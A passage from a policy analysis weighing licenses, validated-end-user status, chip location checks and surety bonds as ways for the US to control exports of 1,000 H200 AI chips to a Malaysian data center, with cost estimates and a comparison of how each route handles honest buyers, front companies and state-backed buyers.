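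Speed here means the number of days until the chips can ship and how well the company can predict that number. Enforcement is the chance that someone finds a breach and penalizes the people responsible. Security concerns the harm that remains, including remote use by barred companies and damage that no payment can repair. In the November 2026 rule, BIS names cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers.

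### The order

The chips fill 125 servers and draw about 1.25 megawatts before cooling, which is very little for Malaysia. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports the trade minister's count of 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of about 200 megawatts each. The license also matters to lenders. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects without a clear way to comply with US rules could have trouble getting funding.

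Under the earlier assumptions, each day of delay costs the company about $33,000, and selling all the chips in China at 1.5 times their price would bring it $15 million. Another assumption is that the government could collect at most $10 million from the company itself, because it would have sold its main asset, the chips.

### The five routes

#### An individual license

BIS and the other departments check the buyer before the sale. They may have classified reports on the buyer, but they know the site mainly from documents. A wait of 62 days, the BIS average, would cost the company $2.0 million. A wait of 135 days, the CSIS survey's median for companies that didn't sell mainly to China, would cost $4.4 million.

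After shipment, enforcement depends on an inspector or an informant. The maximum civil fine would be $60 million, but the government could collect only $10 million. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but Avellar and Grunewald note that arresting someone abroad requires an indictment and extradition through the Justice Department.

#### Validated end user status

The same departments would vet the company once, in more depth. BIS would then see the company's inventory logs and regular reports, so it would learn much more about the site than it does from a license application.

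BIS intended the program to make exports "quick and reliable" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily). That describes a company's second order better than its first, which must wait until the company qualifies. Qualifying might take a company with no operating record six months to a year, although this is a guess. If it costs $5 million, the company recovers the money with its third order of this size, provided the program still exists.

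#### A license exception for chips that report their location

The chips do most of the checking, so BIS learns roughly where they are but little about the company that owns them. If the seller could ship the chips five days after notifying BIS, the delay would cost about $160,000. A breach would carry the same fine, which would be just as hard to collect.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that a chip that doesn't respond to a location check hasn't necessarily been stolen, because some data centers have no outside internet connection and the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. This is a strong argument against requiring location checks on every exported chip, but a weaker one against an exception that buyers choose to use, since a company that can't keep its chips connected could still apply for a license. CSIS itself recommends voluntary verification,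 with simpler terms for firms that accept it.

#### A surety bond alone

Under this option, the surety would do all the checking. It would probably understand the company's finances better than BIS does, but it would have no access to intelligence.

If the surety's visits uncover 60% of diversions and BIS wins 85% of the resulting claims, a diversion has a 51% chance of leading to a paid claim. The bond then has to be about $30 million to make diversion unprofitable on average. At 2% a year for four years, the premiums come to $2.4 million. If underwriting takes 20 days, the delay adds about $700,000.

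#### A bond with location checks and a veto

The surety checks the company, the chips report their location, and BIS compares the names with its classified reports. The whole process takes 25 days, including five for BIS. If better detection raises the chance of a paid claim to 80%, a bond of $18.75 million is enough. Total premiums over four years then fall to $1.5 million, and the total cost, including delay, is $2.3 million.

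#### The results side by side

The 62 days is the only measured figure in the table, and it covers all exports, not just AI chips. The 25% detection rate is Epoch AI's guess about how much smuggling is discovered, and the 95% rate is Grunewald's estimate for random audits. The other three detection rates are assumptions.

| Route | Days to shipment | Cost to an honest buyer (estimate) | Chance of finding a large diversion (estimate) | Most the government could collect (estimate) | Main risk left |
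|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual license | 62 on average | $2.0 million | 25% | $10 million, from the buyer | Resale after delivery |
| Validated end user | 180 to 365 for the first order, then about 5 (estimate) | $5 million to qualify | 50% | $10 million, from the buyer | Resale between reports |
| Exception with location checks | 5 (estimate) | $0.2 million | 90% | $10 million, from the buyer | Shell companies and remote use |
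| Bond alone | 20 (estimate) | $3.1 million | 60% | $30 million, from the surety | State-backed buyers |
| Bond, location checks and veto | 25 (estimate) | $2.3 million | 95% | $18.75 million, from the surety | Remote use hidden by false records |

### When the bond is worth its price

At the average wait, a license costs this company less than the combined bond. The bond is cheaper only if the license would take more than

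$2.32 million ÷ $33,000 ≈ 70 days.

Collateral makes the bond less attractive. If the surety requires $4.5 million in cash collateral, tying up that money for four years could cost another $1.8 million and raise the break-even wait to about 125 days.

A company that trusted the 62-day average would therefore do better to apply for a license. The bond mainly protects it against a very long wait. A third of the companies that gave CSIS their review times reported averages of 300 days or more. A wait that long would cost this company almost $10 million, and it might also lose its financing.

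### Harm that remains

None of the options can bring chips back from Shenzhen, so the number lost depends largely on how soon someone notices that they are leaving. Suppose the owner sells 100 of the 1,000 chips each month. A monthly location check would expose the scheme after the first 100. An inspector who comes every six months might arrive after 600 have gone. If nobody checks after the license review, all 1,000 will be gone in ten months.

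Remote use is a risk under every option, because the company could rent 757 of its 1,000 chips to Chinese customers without crossing the November rule's threshold. BIS could set a lower limit as a condition of a license or an exception, and a bond could guarantee compliance with it, but someone would have to audit the rental records.

### How the ranking changes with the buyer

#### A small university

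A Malaysian university would pay $1.9 million for 64 H200s. A bond would cost it more than a 62-day wait, because the surety's fixed costs were assumed earlier to be $200,000, and the wait costs about $130,000. Validated end user status is not feasible. The exception with location checks is easily the best route, and it carries little risk of large-scale remote use because the 64 chips together reach only about 8% of the threshold.

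#### A front company

The same exception would be the best route for a company that plans to forward all 1,000 chips to China, because nobody examines the buyer first. BIS would soon learn that the chips had never responded from Johor, but by then they would be gone and the owner could set up another company. The exception would need a low limit for new buyers, or a check on who they are.

Suppose that a license review exposes 30% of fronts, a thorough government review 80% and a surety's underwriting 60%. If the surety and BIS work independently, a front gets through the combined route

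0.40 × 0.70 = 28%

of the time. Both may rely on the same forged lease, however, and then the combined route catches fewer.

A front can also try several sureties. If each has a 60% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one of three accepts it is

1 − 0.60³ ≈ 78%.

Sureties would therefore have to report every refusal to BIS, which could warn the others or block the name.

A name check can miss a company owned by a listed one. BIS's suspended rule covers companies at least half owned by listed ones. It was due to take effect again in November 2026, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it until January 10, 2027. A surety could refuse such a company without waiting for the rule.

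#### A state-backed buyer

Losing $18.75 million wouldn't deter a foreign intelligence service. The service might also defeat the location checks, for example by using private fiber links to make a chip seem to be somewhere else, as Avellar and Grunewald warn. Leaving the chips in Johor and using them over the network would be easier still.

Intelligence about the people behind a buyer is the best defense against a government using a front company, so an individual license works best. The combined option comes close if BIS searches the same records, but a five-day name check leaves less time to follow up a suspicion than a 30-day review. A bond alone is the weakest option, because a government can set up a convincing company and provide all the collateral the surety asks for.

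The table compares all three buyers. The figures are estimates based on the assumptions above.

| Route | Cost to the university | Chips a front company gets, on average, from one order of 1,000 | Protection against a state-backed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual license | $130,000 | 700 | Good if intelligence exists and reviewers see it |
| Validated end user | $5 million | 200 | Good, for the same reason |
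| Exception with location checks | $10,000 | Nearly 1,000 | Poor |
| Bond alone | $240,000 | 400, or about 780 if it tries three sureties | Poor |
| Bond, location checks and veto | $250,000 | 280 | Fairly good |

### Should the government or private firms do the checking?

#### Intelligence

Supporters of government review argue that a surety can't see the most important evidence. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s, partly because it relied heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities. The agency later began to judge each country on a much wider range of information. A surety that inspects only the chips it has guaranteed could make the same mistake.

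But secret information is useful only if officials act on it. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Elizabeth Warren wrote that BIS had made no additions to the Entity List between October 9, 2025 and late July 2026, compared with 465 in 2023. She also cited reports that BIS had refused to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, but her count of additions is easy to check because the list is public.

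When the government acts, it can do things that no surety can. On November 24, 2026, it put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, according to Mustaffa. Malaysia's trade ministry then had the country's investment authority tell data center operators not to host those companies, lease them space or provide them services. A surety could only have refused to guarantee Megaspeed's next order. But the listing came about a year after the period in which Bloomberg counted 136,000 processors going to Megaspeed.

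#### Foreign policy

Some decisions about chips are really decisions about relations with another country. For example, BIS suspended its rule on half-owned companies for the trade truce with China, and no surety could decide whether that truce was worth the risk.

Officials still don't have to decide every order. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. In that case, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council made the policy through a general rule. Once a rule defines which countries and users are acceptable, checking whether 125 servers are in a building in Johor takes no diplomatic judgment.

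#### Harm that money can't repair

The best argument for keeping a government veto is that a surety can lose no more than the penal sum, however much harm the public suffers. If the chips in this order helped a hostile government design a weapon, the surety would still owe at most $18.75 million. It would therefore spend too little on preventing rare disasters, even if it were very good at preventing ordinary smuggling.

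The risk of irreversible harm is a weaker argument for the present licensing system, which checks exports mostly before delivery. That risk is a reason for close checks after delivery as well.

#### Capacity and incentives

Private firms can grow with the number of orders. The premiums on this order come to $1.5 million over four years. If one buyer in 50 diverts its chips and the surety recovers nothing, the expected cost of claims is about $300,000, which leaves $1.2 million for inspections, capital and profit. BIS can't charge for its work, so when applications increase, its budget doesn't grow unless Congress provides more money.

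Licensing officials and sureties also have different incentives. An official who approves a smuggler may face a congressional hearing, but one who keeps an honest company waiting for a year usually faces no penalty. A surety loses business if it is too slow, and it can lose money if it approves a smuggler. Sureties should therefore be quicker with ordinary buyers, as long as BIS makes claims often enough for them to take that risk seriously.

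The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* proposes a middle course, in which BIS, a chip company and an outside monitor would work together. The monitor would watch the chips but wouldn't have to pay if they disappeared. Kit Conklin, who wrote the article, is an executive at the compliance company Exiger, so he has a professional interest in such arrangements. He concedes that BIS would need its own staff to deal with millions of readings a day, so private checks can create work for the government as well as reduce it.

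The two sides disagree less about the Johor company than their arguments suggest. A surety can probably handle an ordinary data center that wants to resell chips for a profit, but it can't handle a foreign intelligence service. How much government review each order needs therefore depends on how many buyers are foreign intelligence services, and on whether officials can recognize them from their files. The public evidence doesn't settle either question.

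### Why not give BIS more money?

CSIS argues that technology can't replace enforcement based on intelligence. It wants more BIS staff, better tools for analyzing supply chains, and attachés in the places where smugglers operate. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, nearly double the roughly $235 million it had for 2026.

Faster licensing would take only a small part of that. BIS processed about 7,400 fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023. At the 2023 rate of 174 per position, handling that many more would take

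7,400 ÷ 174 ≈ 43 people.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Chip Security Act implies a cost of about $240,000 per employee a year, so 43 new employees would cost about $10 million. If they brought the average wait back from 62 days to 38, the Johor company would save nearly $800,000 on its order, and thirteen such orders would save as much as the new staff cost.

Inspections look affordable too. Visiting all 117 Malaysian data centers four times a year would take 468 visits. At $30,000 each, ten times Grunewald's estimate, they would cost $14 million a year. Adding the licensing staff brings the total to $24 million, or 11% of the proposed increase.

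Sureties could easily cost more. If buyers placed 16 orders like this one every year, their premiums would eventually reach the same $24 million a year. Buyers rather than taxpayers would pay the premiums, and part of the money would go to the government in claims. But honest companies would still pay a lot for checks that BIS could make itself.

Even with the money, BIS would need Malaysia's permission to inspect so often, and more reviewers couldn't release an application that is waiting for a political appointee. Congress would also have to reserve some of the new money for licensing, and a later Congress could take it away.

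A larger BIS budget would also make the combined route work better, because BIS would need staff to check names within five days, act when chips stop responding and file claims on time. Without those staff, a surety could collect premiums for years on missing chips that nobody was looking for.
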